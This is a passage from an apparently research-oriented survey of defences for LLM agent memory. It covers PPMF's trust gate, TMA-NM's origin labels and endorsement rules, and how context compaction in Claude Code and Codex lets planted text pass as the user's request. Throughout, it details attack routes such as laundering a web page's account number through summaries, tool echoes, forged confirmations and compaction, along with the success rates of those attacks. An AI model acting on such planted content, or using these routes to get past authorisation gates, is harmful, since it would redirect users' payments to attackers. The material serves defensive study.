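2. Otherwise, it puts the call's targets, such as web addresses, accounts, files and workflow codes, into a standard form and looks for them in the metadata of the retrieved memories.
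3. An exact match takes precedence over an alias, and an alias counts only if the platform's own records resolve it.
4. If several memories match, the software keeps them all and uses the lowest trust level among them.
5. If the match is partial, ambiguous or missing, every retrieved memory counts as support, so the least trusted one decides.

The gate then compares the result with the level that the action requires:

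| Class of action | Examples | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Searching, inspecting a page | External |
| Navigate | Opening a saved workflow or an account page | User history |
| Effect | Posting, sending email, deleting a file | User-confirmed |
| Purchase | Paying, booking, checking out | User-confirmed |
| Credential | Changing a password | User-confirmed |

The operator assigns these classes based on the tools' descriptions before the agent runs. Xu and colleagues tested the matching on 100 cases with colliding targets, aliases, partial matches, missing identifiers and unrelated confirmed memories. The gate blocked all 50 unauthorised actions and allowed all 50 confirmed ones.

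The published steps leave some room for error because the model writes the tool call and could cite a confirmed memory while taking the account number from somewhere else. Comparing the confirmation's target with the account in the call would catch this. The paper's description of confirmations implies such a comparison, but the first step doesn't mention it. Identifiers are also lost when data passes through the model, so *PACE* (2026), which follows values from one tool call to the next, can prove its guarantee only for a narrow set of cases.

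The last step uses the lowest trust level among the retrieved memories, so it is cautious only if they include the untrusted one. If the agent took a value from a page it never saved and retrieved only trusted memories, that level would still be high. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records a set of sources for each argument and avoids this problem by treating any source it cannot identify as adversarial.

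### The Acme note, claim by claim

PPMF's rule divides the sentence "Acme is paid on the 1st, to the account ending 4471" into two claims:

| Claim | Supporting source | Authority | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme is paid on the 1st | User's message | User history | Opening the saved payment page |
| The account ends in 4471 | Web page | External | Searching for the account |

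The date keeps the user's authority even though it shares a sentence with the account number. Neither claim's label includes the registry, because the tax number doesn't support either one.

Neither claim is enough to authorize a payment, because payments need user-confirmed support. A remark in an earlier conversation would presumably rank only as user history. If the user confirms the account through the interface, the agent can pay it.

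The record has only one trust field, and the paper doesn't explain how a single note would hold both labels. The software could split the note into two records, or keep a separate source for each target in the metadata. If it gave the whole record its lowest trust level instead, the date would be labeled external again, and PPMF would lose its advantage over the ordinary join.

The software does not match dates or amounts as targets, so once the account has a confirmation, none of the published steps check whether the payment date came from the user or from a page.

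### A number that appears in neither source

A copied number is easy to trace because the digits 4471 are the same on the page and in the note. Suppose instead that the user says she pays Acme $2,000 a month, and a web page claims that Acme has raised its prices by 15%. The model combines the two and stores "Acme is owed $2,300 a month".

| Value | Sources behind it | Level under the rule | What a search for the number finds |
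|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | User's message | User history | User's message |
| 15% | Web page | External | Web page |
| $2,300 | Both | External | Nothing, or an unrelated note |

The rule gives the right answer for $2,300 because the figure depends on both sources and so has only the page's authority. But the software can apply the rule only if it knows that the page is one of the sources, and it may not know this because the model did the multiplication internally. If the user has confirmed Acme's account, the software finds an exact match, and the published steps would let a payment of $2,300 through unless the confirmation was limited to $2,000.

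Matching amounts as well would help only partly. A search for 2,300 would usually find no source, so the software would fall back on the label of the least trusted memory it had retrieved. But if the user had once set a travel budget of $2,300, the search would find that note and label the inflated payment with her authority.

It is safer to have a tool do the arithmetic, so that the software sees both inputs. PACT, a system described in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), joins the labels of two values when it combines them and keeps any checks that either value still has to pass. It then tests each argument of a tool call against a rule for that argument. Only an explicit certificate can raise trust, and the certificate covers a bounded value in a particular role. For example, an operator could certify an amount up to 5% above the last confirmed payment, which would exclude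 $2,300.

Combining sentences can also create new claims, and a calculator would not help with those. If the user says she pays all her suppliers on the 1st, and a web page lists Acme as one of them, the model may store that she pays Acme on the 1st, which she never said. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) addresses such memories with DERIVAUDIT, an audit that looks for support outside the sources attached to a memory and examines what meaning the combination added.

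### How often the summaries lost their source

Each PPMF test has two stages. A model first turns a set of observations into a memory, and an agent later retrieves that memory and may take a high-risk action that the user has not authorised. The tests measure attack success and a laundering rate, which is the share of malicious cases in which the memory presented outside content as the user's history, workflow or confirmation.

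Six small open models from 2023 and 2024 wrote the memories. The table gives results with no defence in place, for a set of 30 handmade attacks and a set of 96 attacks adapted from AgentDojo.

| Memory writer | Handmade: attack success | Handmade: laundered | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: laundered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.7% | 86.7% | 5.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 8.3% | 99.0% |
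| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 100% | 10.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.3% | 100% | 49.0% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.0% | 90.0% | 5.2% | 96.9% |

In the AgentDojo cases, nearly every memory had lost its source, although most did not lead to the attacker's action. Xu and colleagues conclude that a low attack rate doesn't make a memory safe, because the outside content now has an authority it should not have. An agent with other tools, or a more trusting one, might act on the same memory. The prompt asked the models for helpful memories without telling them to track sources, so these rates describe what the models did by default and don't show that they were unable to keep the source.

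PPMF allowed none of the attacks in any of the main tests. Zero failures in the set of 629 attacks taken from AgentDojo runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.5%. PPMF allowed every confirmed action in the main comparison.

These perfect scores are largely due to the design of the tests. One test with 3,680 web pages paired every malicious page with an unconfirmed action and every harmless page with a confirmed one, so a rule that checked only for confirmation and ignored the memory's source would also have scored perfectly. On the AgentDojo cases with Qwen2.5-14B, the undefended agent completed one of the 24 confirmed tasks, while the agent with PPMF completed all 24. A gate can only refuse calls, so the improvement must have come from the confirmation records and different memories that PPMF was given.

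### Filters and partial versions

The text filters did badly once a model had rewritten the attack. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, a filter for typical injection phrases stopped none of the handmade attacks. A broader filter that looked for links, payments and passwords reduced attack success from 93.3% to 20.0%, but also blocked half of the confirmed actions. Neither filter made any difference against a second set of attacks with more indirect wording. Both filters were lists of patterns, so these results are weak evidence of how trained detectors such as PromptArmor would perform.

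The researchers also tested parts of PPMF separately. With Qwen2.5-3B as the writer, attack success was as follows:

| Version | Handmade | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7% | 8.3% |
| Filter for signs of the source, ordinary summaries | 86.7% | 8.3% |
| Summaries that mention their source, no gate | 96.7% | 21.9% |
| Gate, without reliable source records | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries that mention their source, with the filter | 0% | 0% |
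| Full PPMF | 0% | 0% |

Filtering ordinary summaries had no effect because they had already lost the signs of the source. Mentioning the source without enforcing anything made matters worse, perhaps because the more careful summaries also kept more of the attacker's details. The gate without source records blocked every attack in the handmade set, but also blocked every confirmed action.

In the fifth row, a filter that read the better summaries did as well as full PPMF and blocked no confirmed actions. The same happened in the other two settings. The tests therefore support recording the source before the model writes its summary, but they don't show how much the argument matching and the action classes add. The platform's records should matter when the text contains fake confirmations, for example, because a filter that relies on the text can accept them as real.

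### Missing and forged labels

PPMF refuses a high-risk action when it can't find enough authority for it, so gaps in its records cost usefulness. Wrong records are more dangerous. Xu and colleagues altered the metadata in 726 cases taken from AgentDojo runs:

| Change to the metadata | Attack success | Confirmed actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of sources missing | 0% | 88.7% |
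| 20% of sources missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 20% of confirmations missing | 0% | 78.4% |
| 10% of sources changed to user history | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of actions relabelled as reading | 11.2% | 100% |

Falsely labelling a source as user history did no harm because every tested attack needed a confirmation. It could still do harm in navigation, which user history alone can authorise. Forging confirmations or lowering the risk class let through roughly one attack for each false label. The gate relies only on these labels, so an operator who gives a new payment tool the wrong class in effect removes its protection.

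False blocks also occurred when the agent failed to retrieve the right memory. With 20 distracting memories in the store and ten retrieved at a time, the agent found the confirmed memory in 79.4% of cases and completed the same share of confirmed actions. Retrieving 20 memories at a time raised both figures to 99.0%.

In 150 tests of ordinary use (recalling a fact, continuing a workflow or reusing a preference), PPMF required no extra confirmations. In another 50 cases, the agent lacked the authority for a high-risk action, and one confirmation was enough each time. Each test covered a single action, so the results don't show how many confirmation requests a user would get in a week.

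### What newer models do with the source

Xu and colleagues also tested PPMF on memories derived from runs of the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Every attack succeeded without a defence, and PPMF again blocked them all. Nobody has published a test of PPMF with a current frontier model as the writer, but there is newer evidence on laundering.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven sets of instructions for writing memories. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations that differed only in where one claim came from. In one version it came from the user, and in the other it came from a source such as a tool result or the assistant. A judge model then checked whether the memory gave the claim in the second version more authority than its source allowed.

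This happened in 17.8% of cases on average, far below the rates in the PPMF tests, mostly because the models left the claim out in 74.0% of cases. When they kept it, they raised its authority about 68% of the time. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 5.2%, but it kept only 11.2% of the claims. Among the claims the models kept that combined evidence from the user and a tool, as the $2,300 does, 83% gained authority.

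Newer models can do much better when told to preserve who said what. When the researchers marked the claim as something to store, its authority rose in 55.8% of all cases. Adding that instruction to the prompt cut the rate to 9.9%. The rate was 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.3% for GPT-5.5, but 29.7% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

Commercial memory software may not give such instructions. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, planted ten tentative remarks about a colleague's access rights. Mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, rewrote all ten as plain facts, while a store that saved the original wording kept them tentative. The sample was small, with ten remarks about one subject, and Kwon used the same model to extract the memories in both products.

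Zhan and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence for labelling memories individually. They ran the whole process from conversation to tool call on the 350 pairs, with Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the memories and choosing the actions:

| Labels on the memories | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 of 350 | 139 of 350 |
| The conversation's most restrictive label on every memory | 0 of 350 | 0 of 350 |
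| A separate label for each memory | 0 of 350 | 140 of 350 |

The blanket label made memory useless for these actions, while separate labels didn't hinder them. Even with separate labels, the agent completed fewer than half of the authorised actions. In 94 of the 350 cases, the memory lacked the claim the action needed. In another 116, the claim was in memory, but the agent still didn't make the required call.

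To produce the separate labels, another model, Qwen3.7-Max, chose the message that best supported each memory. Software then labeled the memory according to who had written that message. Compared with a stricter reference, also produced by a model, this method gave too much authority to 0.6% of all memories and 2.5% of those that came from tools. No one was trying to mislead the model in this test.

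In this setup, the labels were also only text in the agent's input, with no gate to enforce them. In a separate test with correct labels, GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions, which a gate like PPMF's would have blocked. But a gate would not help with the $2,300, because Qwen3.7-Max had to choose a single supporting message for each memory, and no single message supports that number.

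## How TMA-NM fixes trust at the origin and limits who may raise it

PPMF raises a memory's trust only when the user confirms that memory. TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), which Louck published in June 2026, also lets two independent trusted parties raise trust by vouching for a value, such as an account number. This could spare the user many confirmations, but it gives an attacker a reason to fake agreement, and much of the design is meant to prevent such faking.

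### Trust set by the channel

When the agent stores a memory, a monitor outside the model labels it by the channel it came through: the user's prompt, an authenticated tool, the agent's own writing or an outside source. The label doesn't depend on the memory's text, so a web page containing "finance has verified this account" is still labeled an outside source.

The label determines what the memory can do. Memories from the user or a trusted tool can support consequential actions such as payments. The agent's own notes can only inform, and outside content can't support any such action. The levels run

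untrusted < agent < trusted,

so a higher level means more trust, as in Biba's model. A memory derived from several sources gets the level of the least trusted one. Taking the lowest level here has the same effect as the join in FIDES, where a higher label is more restrictive. The whole Acme note therefore becomes untrusted, including the payment date.

The monitor has no access to what happens inside a tool, so it gives the output the trust level of the least trusted argument or memory that the agent passed in. The output counts as trusted only if all of those inputs were trusted and the operator has listed the tool as an authoritative source.

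This rule leaves a gap because it covers only what the agent passes to the tool. If the agent looks up "Acme", a name the user typed, in a listed supplier directory, the result is trusted even if an outsider has edited Acme's entry. FIDES also joins the label of any stored data the tool may have read into the result's label, which would mark the result as untrusted if that data were labeled correctly.

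### Three ways to hide an origin

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise a memory's trust without the agreement of any trusted party. If D(x) is the trust level that the defence gives to memory x, and τ is a series of changes an attacker can bring about, the defence is malleable when

D(τ(x)) > D(x) for some x and τ.

The paper covers three such changes, all forms of laundering. The table shows them applied to the account number from the web page, with the attack success rates Louck measured on undefended agents.

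| Form of laundering | What happens to the number | Success, no defence | TMA-NM's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The agent restates it in a note of its own | 74% | The note keeps the page's level |
| Echo through a trusted tool | A trusted tool receives the page's text and returns it as its own output | 68% | The output takes the level of its input |
| False agreement | Several outside sources repeat it | 61% | Untrusted sources never count as support |

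### Two trusted parties or one approval

Before a consequential action runs, the gate takes the value that matters for security, such as the account or the recipient, and makes these checks:

1. If no untrusted memory that the agent retrieved supports the value, the action runs.
2. If at least two independent trusted parties back the same value, the action runs.
3. If the user has approved this exact action, the gate uses up the approval and the action runs.
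4. Otherwise, the gate refuses.

An approval covers one tool, value and amount, and includes a timestamp and a random number that prevents reuse. If the account changes after the user approves the payment, the approval becomes invalid. These approvals are stricter than the scoped confirmations in PPMF, and much stricter than those in *PerMIT*, which lets the agent reuse a confirmed value with the same tool.

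If the company's accounting system and its bank both list an account ending in 4471 for Acme, the agent can pay without asking, even though it first found the number on a web page. With only one of these records, it would have to ask the user, and ask again next month.

The rule for tools restricts how the agent can collect this support. If the agent asks the bank whether 4471 is Acme's account, the question contains digits from the page, so the answer is untrusted and doesn't count. The agent has to ask for Acme's account using only the name the user supplied, and the bank has to return the number. This is inconvenient, but without the rule, a tool that repeated the number from the question could count as a witness.

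The second check also raises the trust of each untrusted memory as a whole. If the note from the page also contains a phone number for payment queries, the published algorithm raises the trust of that number too, although nobody has vouched for it. A separate label for each claim would limit the raised trust to the value that the two parties backed.

### Endorsement that an attacker cannot trigger

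TMA-NM draws on the theory of nonmalleable information flow by Cecchetti and colleagues. Cecchetti explains in his dissertation that the theory is needed because traditional systems give strong integrity guarantees only if they never endorse anything, but real systems have to.

In the theory, robust declassification prevents an attacker from influencing which secrets a program releases. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) calls the equivalent requirement on trust robust endorsement. An attacker should not be able to cause an endorsement directly or by influencing the decision to make it.

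Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and endorsement is an explicit operation. The integrity label of an endorsed value is

ℓ_result = pc ⊔ ℓ_target,

where ℓ_target is the label the program requests and pc is the label of whatever determined that this step would run. A higher label is again more restrictive here.

Suppose a program endorses the number 4471 only if the web page contains the word "verified". The program requests T, but the page's content determines whether the endorsement runs, so pc is U and the result is U ⊔ T = U. The endorsement runs, but the number stays untrusted. Garby and colleagues include a test program that does this, and its value stays untrusted too. If the user's answer had determined whether the endorsement ran, pc would have been T and the number would have become trusted.

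An earlier endorsement can defeat the rule. If the program first endorses the word "verified", the decision that depends on it looks trusted, and so does the endorsement of 4471. To prevent such chains, Garby and colleagues mark every endorsed value and block any endorsement that depends on a marked value. They also stop code written by the model from using the unrestricted operation. They have not yet formally defined what these measures guarantee.

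Their agent, Randori, uses the unrestricted endorsement operation, but the model writes the program before it sees any untrusted data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with Qwen3.7-plus, it succeeded in 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attempts. Some of the endorsed values were account numbers from untrusted files. The pc rule prevents a file's contents from triggering their own endorsement, but it doesn't check that the account number is right. The justification for trusting the number is that the user asked the agent to pay the bill in that file.

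Cecchetti and colleagues add a condition called transparent endorsement, which Louck describes as a ban on using untrusted data to justify trusting that same data. The original paper defines it differently, as a rule that a program may endorse information only if the provider of that information could have read it. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, Bob might be unable to read Alice's bid but still able to submit a value computed as her bid plus one. If the auctioneer endorses that value as Bob's own bid, Bob always wins.

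The condition affects merged memories. The Acme sentence is untrusted and secret, and the page's author can't read the payment date in it. Under the rules of Cecchetti and colleagues, a program couldn't endorse the whole sentence, but it could endorse the public account number before merging it with the date. TMA-NM's trust levels don't record secrecy, so they can't express this distinction.

### What the three theorems cover

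Louck modelled memory writing, retrieval and action in TLA⁺, a language for describing systems formally, and had a program check every state the model could reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted parties. It is secure if no untrusted memory ever authorises a consequential action without support from two trusted parties or fresh approval from the user.

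Theorem T1 states that a gate is unsafe if it decides from a memory's content, or from a derivation link inferred from the content. The checker found a short counterexample in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it. T2 states that the model becomes unsafe without write-time labels. T3 states that TMA-NM's rule is safe in all 3,270 reachable states.

To go beyond three slots and two sessions, Louck also used an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no single step can break. The checker confirmed the invariant for the small model, even when starting from states the system could never reach. Louck then argued by hand that the same reasoning works for any number of memories and sessions, because none of the steps depends on how many there are. Louck leaves a complete machine-checked proof to future work. Jiang and colleagues used Lean,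 a program that checks proofs, to prove integrity theorems for runs of any length, but for a different design.

T3 is a weaker result than it may sound. In the TLA⁺ model, the step that performs an action requires the same condition that defines security, so the state after that step is secure by construction. The theorem confirms that nothing else in the TLA⁺ model can bypass this gate. It does not show that a real monitor can recognise which memories a language model derived from untrusted text, because every memory in the TLA⁺ model keeps its true origin.

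The proof also works because paraphrasing changes only content and derivation links, which the modelled gate never reads. A memory whose trust the system has already raised therefore also keeps that trust when paraphrased. For example, if two parties back a note with Acme's correct account number and the agent later rewrites the note with a different number, the model still treats the note as trusted. The published algorithm compares values before each action, but T3 doesn't cover that comparison.

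### Results on eight models

Louck tested five defences on eight models, including GPT-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model faced each type of attack 24 times. The "direct" column shows results for planted memories that had not been laundered.

| Defence | Direct attacks succeeded | Laundered attacks succeeded | Legitimate actions with trusted support allowed | Legitimate actions without it allowed automatically |
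|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content score | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

For each form of laundering, none of 192 attacks succeeded against TMA-NM. If the runs were independent, the true success rate could still be up to 2%. But the runs may not have been independent, because the undefended success rate was exactly 67% in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and attack, which suggests that the outcome often depended on a few repeated scenarios.

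The 100% figure for legitimate actions covers only those with enough trusted support. TMA-NM sent every other legitimate action to the user for confirmation. That may be right for a payment based on a web page, but the table doesn't show how often users would have to confirm actions in ordinary use.

Another study, covering 12 areas of work such as finance and healthcare, tested each part of TMA-NM by removing it. Without labels set by origin, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Without endorsement, no attack succeeded, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%. In these tests, endorsement therefore added no protection but let the agent complete tasks that the labels would otherwise block. The log of decisions makes later tampering detectable, and removing it changed neither the attack success rate nor task completion.

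The same study tested attacks whose planted text included forged claims of verification. These attacks succeeded in 22.2% of runs without a defence, 12.9% with a model that looked for malicious memories, and none with TMA-NM. In a separate test, Louck varied how suspicious a memory had to look before a similar detector blocked it. At the settings where the detector allowed every legitimate action, at least 25.9% of laundered attacks succeeded, and it stopped all of them only when it blocked everything.

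The test most relevant to consolidation used Mem0, which rewrites memories as it stores them. The monitor kept the origins and its count of trusted sources in a separate record, so Mem0 could not change them by merging text. Across six models, half of the 96 attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with TMA-NM. The agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions with or without TMA-NM, and the one failure was a formatting error by the model. However, the test had only two attack scenarios and two legitimate ones. Louck explains how the count survives merging, but not how the monitor matches a merged memory to all of its original sources.

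### Baselines built by the author

Louck wrote the rules for the competing defences, and those rules explain many of the results. The baseline for information-flow control treats everything retrieved from memory as trusted, so it has the same success rates as no defence. It is described as representing CaMeL and FIDES, but the formal model of FIDES keeps labels on stored data. Jiang and colleagues similarly object that the failures concern this configuration and do not show that every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES would fail the same way.

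The 47% for lineage also follows from the baseline's rule. If the baseline lets through every attack that uses a summary or a tool echo and stops every false agreement, the three rates are 74%, 68% and 0%, which average 47%. Louck grants this baseline perfect derivation links, but defines laundering through a summary as a change that removes the link. So the result measures what happens once the link is gone, not how often a lineage system would lose it.

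The study with the 12 areas of work used a different lineage rule from the one in *MemLineage*. That rule let through 24.4% of undisguised attacks because it allowed correctly labelled outside memories to support actions unless the memories conflicted with a trusted registry. *MemLineage* describes a gate that restricts an action supported by an outside memory, whether or not a registry contradicts that memory, so the 24.4% figure is poor evidence about MemLineage.

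### Lineage with a stricter default

Louck's test of MemLineage's two defaults for memories with no strong parent also covered echoes through a trusted tool. It used three models:

| Rule | Attacks through a summary | Attacks through a tool echo | Legitimate actions, clear origin | Legitimate actions, unclear origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage, trust by default | 78% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage, refuse by default | 0% | 74% | 100% | 0% |
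| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The stricter default stops the summaries but not the echo. For the echo, the baseline finds a clear link to a trusted tool, so it never applies the default. Louck concludes that no default can fix a gate that relies on such links.

This conclusion does not extend to MemLineage's Coarse option, which the test left out. Coarse gives every recorded parent full weight. If the agent retrieves the Acme page and summarises it, the page is a parent of the summary however the summary is worded, and no default applies. The same should hold if the agent passes the page to a trusted tool and stores the reply, provided the page is still in the list of parents.

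T1 doesn't rule out Coarse either, because the theorem concerns links that can be worked out from the content, and Coarse takes its links from the software's record of what the agent read. Coarse still needs a complete list of parents, but it spreads taint in much the same way as TMA-NM. Louck nearly concedes this by saying that a lineage system with labels tied to origin would be an instance of TMA-NM. TMA-NM mainly adds the rule for endorsement by trusted parties.

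### How the monitor knows what shaped a note

TMA-NM requires a note derived from a web page to keep the page's level, but it also forbids the gate from relying on derivation links. Something still has to record that the note came from the page. The monitor could taint everything the model writes after reading the page, as RTW-A does, but this would cause label creep. It could instead keep a list of sources for each note, but making that list complete is difficult, as it is in MemLineage.

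The main benchmark didn't have to solve this problem, because the test software supplied each memory's origin. If the monitor can't inspect a deployed agent's model, Louck says, finding which memory supplied a value would require labels that follow individual values through the system. The study across 12 areas of work used text matching instead, which Louck acknowledges an attacker could evade by disguising the value.

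The gap could matter for the $2,300 payment in the PPMF example, which the model calculated from the user's figure and a page's claimed increase. No untrusted memory contains that number, so a gate that looks for matching values would find no untrusted support and let the payment through at the first check. Louck lists values assembled from fragments in the model's context as an unsolved case.

TMA-NM's published algorithm would also allow the payment in the NeuroTaint example, because the account and the amount both came from the user. But the agent made that payment because of a warning that Acme would stop deliveries, and the TMA-NM paper's stated goal is that no untrusted memory should cause a consequential action without trusted support or approval. TMA-NM's algorithm has no equivalent of the pc that SPA and the LLMbda calculus use to address this.

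### Who decides that two parties are independent

Louck counts two parties as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators, and no shared upstream data source. The monitor records each party's domain and counts two parties from the same domain as one.

In a test on three models, no attack succeeded with one compromised party and a threshold of two. With two compromised parties from the same domain, 67% of attacks succeeded when the monitor simply counted parties, and none succeeded when it checked their domains. When the two compromised parties came from different domains, 67% of attacks succeeded, and raising the threshold to three stopped them.

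These results depend on an operator giving the monitor the correct domains. Suppose a forged letter persuades Acme's customer to change the account number in its accounting system, and an employee then copies the new number into the bank's list of payees. The two systems have different administrators and identities, and neither has been hacked, but both now contain the attacker's account number. A digital signature would prove which system returned the number, but it wouldn't show that both systems' entries came from the same letter.

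Many values won't have two trusted sources. Louck recommends a threshold of two for routine, reversible actions and at least three for large payments or changes to permissions, but leaves open how often a value would have enough sources. A large company might have several records of a supplier's account, but a personal assistant often won't, so its user would have to approve most such actions.

Jiang and colleagues propose collecting endorsements from a community of users instead. When enough people have confirmed the same content for the same tool, others can use it without checking it again. Each identity counts once per entry, so repeating a claim doesn't help. However, an attacker with many identities can still gain influence, and honest reviewers can make mistakes. In tests with up to 90 agents, no direct injection reached the approved level. This approach could suit shared advice on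 repairing a phone connection, but it would be less useful for a supplier's account number that only a few customers know.

### Answers that the gate lets through

TMA-NM restricts the agent's actions but not what it tells the user. Planted memories can still bias the agent's recommendations and factual answers, and Louck reports that this bias remained high under every defence tested. The agent can show where the information came from, but the user has to notice the source and understand what it implies.

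A biased answer can also lead to an action later. Suppose the user asks for Acme's account number, and the agent replies with the digits from the web page. If she types them into her next request, they arrive through her own channel and the monitor labels them as hers, whether she checked the number first or just copied it from the agent's reply.

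## What compaction does to the user's authority in Claude Code and Codex

Most of the designs so far trust what arrives through the user's own channel. Compaction can put other people's text into that channel, because an agent's harness (the software that runs it) may present a model-written summary as a message from the user. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) studies this in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Under an ordinary inheritance rule, a summary that draws on a web page would get the page's label, U. Placing the summary among the user's messages in effect labels it T, although nobody decided to endorse it.

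### Permissions derived from the request

Some defences control an agent without labelling its data. A request-derived authoriser uses the user's request to determine, before any tool runs, which actions the agent may take. In Progent, the authoriser that Fei and colleagues mainly tested, a model writes a policy that lists the permitted tools and restricts their arguments. Ordinary software then checks every call against the policy. If a user asks how much she spent in March, the policy allows the agent to read transactions but not to send money. If the agent then follows a payment instruction planted in a transaction, the software blocks the payment.

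This protection depends on the authoriser reading what the user actually said. Progent takes the request from the latest user message, a position in the conversation that the researchers call the request slot.

Progent normally derives its policy once per session, so neither a later summary nor a later request can change it. In a test with two tasks per session, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions under a fixed policy, compared with 41 of 60 when the researchers derived a new policy for each request. They used per-request policies in their main tests, so those results don't apply to Progent as its developers set it up. The per-request setup does resemble commercial products whose reviewers judge each action against the user's messages.

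### A summary in the user's place

In all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, the summary became the latest user message. The large number is weaker evidence than it seems, because fixed code determines where the summary goes and the Codex sessions triggered compaction at only 15,000 tokens. The Codex count covers compaction by the program itself. OpenAI's *Compaction* documents a separate method that runs on the company's servers. The code of eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI and OpenHands, also inserts the summary as a user message.

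In the March example, the summary may list the blocked payment as unfinished work. When the user next asks the agent to continue, the authoriser treats the summary as her request, writes a policy that permits one transfer to the attacker's account, and enforces that policy correctly.

The researchers checked that the summary's position caused the change by varying only what filled the request slot or where the summary went. With the summary in the slot, 16 of 30 new policies named the attacker's account. With the same text presented as a tool result, none of 28 policies changed. When the user restated her request in her own words, 5 of 30 policies became broader, but none named the attacker.

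In a larger test, GPT-4o-mini was the agent and also wrote the summaries. The attacker's action succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 without it. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models flag planted instructions much more reliably, though they are less reliable at flagging planted facts than planted instructions.

### The rent payment

In the clearest example, a user gives the agent the account number for paying her landlord and asks what a notice says. The notice was written by an attacker and gives a different account number. After the session compacts, she asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

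GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries, using the compaction prompts of Claude Code and Codex. GPT-4o or GPT-5.5 then wrote a policy from the summaries. The table shows how often that policy would have let the agent pay the attacker's account.

| What the notice contains | Summaries that flagged the account | From the summary, GPT-4o | From the summary, GPT-5.5 | From the user's own words, each model |
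|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change of account, stated as fact | 16 of 160 | 137 of 160 | 68 of 160 | 0 of 40 |
| A bare account field | 14 of 159 | 153 of 160 | 121 of 160 | 0 of 40 |
| An instruction to the agent | 159 of 159 | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 | 0 of 40 |

For the two notices without an instruction, the policy accepted the attacker's account in 91% of cases with GPT-4o and 59% with GPT-5.5. The summaries had recorded the account from the notice next to the user's own, and the authoriser treated both as the user's.

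These percentages describe what was permitted, not whether the attacker was paid. When the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini act on the summaries, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs under the summary's policy. Under a policy derived from the user's words, it tried to pay the attacker 34 times, and the software blocked every attempt.

Removing the summary from the request slot would not have been enough to protect the user. "Pay this month's rent" doesn't name an account, so a policy derived from that message alone did not restrict the recipient in any session.

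### Why planted facts pass without a warning

Across three groups of AgentDojo tasks, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged a planted instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's identifier, such as an account number or email address. When summaries were written with the prompts that products ship, the policy named the identifier in 7 of 230 cases with such a warning and 349 of 536 without one. Other features of the summaries could explain some of that difference, so the researchers also inserted a one-sentence warning into 150 of them and changed nothing else. This reduced the number of policies naming the identifier from 92 to 58.

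An account number stands out less in a landlord's notice than an instruction addressed to the agent, and a model that flagged every account number would also flag the genuine ones. In live Claude Code sessions, the summaries flagged planted instructions in 16 of the 17 cases where they kept the account number. When the notice contained only an account field, every summary that kept the number stated it without flagging it, and four of the five resulting policies would have let the agent redirect the rent.

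The summary could instead leave such numbers out. If it does, the model writing the policy would have to guess the attacker's number. Fei and colleagues prove that the chance of its appearing in the policy is at most

ℓ² × 2^(−h),

where ℓ is the length of the policy in characters and h measures, in bits, how hard the number is to guess. For a random 20-digit account number and a policy of 1,000 characters, the chance is below one in ten trillion. For four digits such as 4471, the formula gives a value above 1 and so says nothing. In the tests, 918 of 1,472 summaries dropped the attacker's identifier, and none of the resulting policies named it.

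However, a policy can allow a payment without naming the account. Of 410 banking policies whose summaries had dropped the account number, 78 still allowed the attacker's transfer because they did not restrict the recipient. In 80 runs under such policies, from banking and office tasks, the agent completed the attacker's action 26 times. Each time, it reread the planted text and supplied the missing account.

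### The text-only bound

Fei and colleagues also prove a limit for any authoriser that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote which part. This includes a model that writes a summary followed by a model that writes a policy. Let P_L be the probability distribution of everything they read when a legitimate source wrote the notice, and P_A the distribution when an attacker wrote it. Let p_L and p_A be the chances that the policy admits a payment to the notice's account in each case. Then

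p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions,

TV(P_L, P_A) = ½ Σ |P_L(t) − P_A(t)|,

where the sum covers every possible text t. It is 0 if genuine and forged texts have the same distribution, and 1 if no text could come from both.

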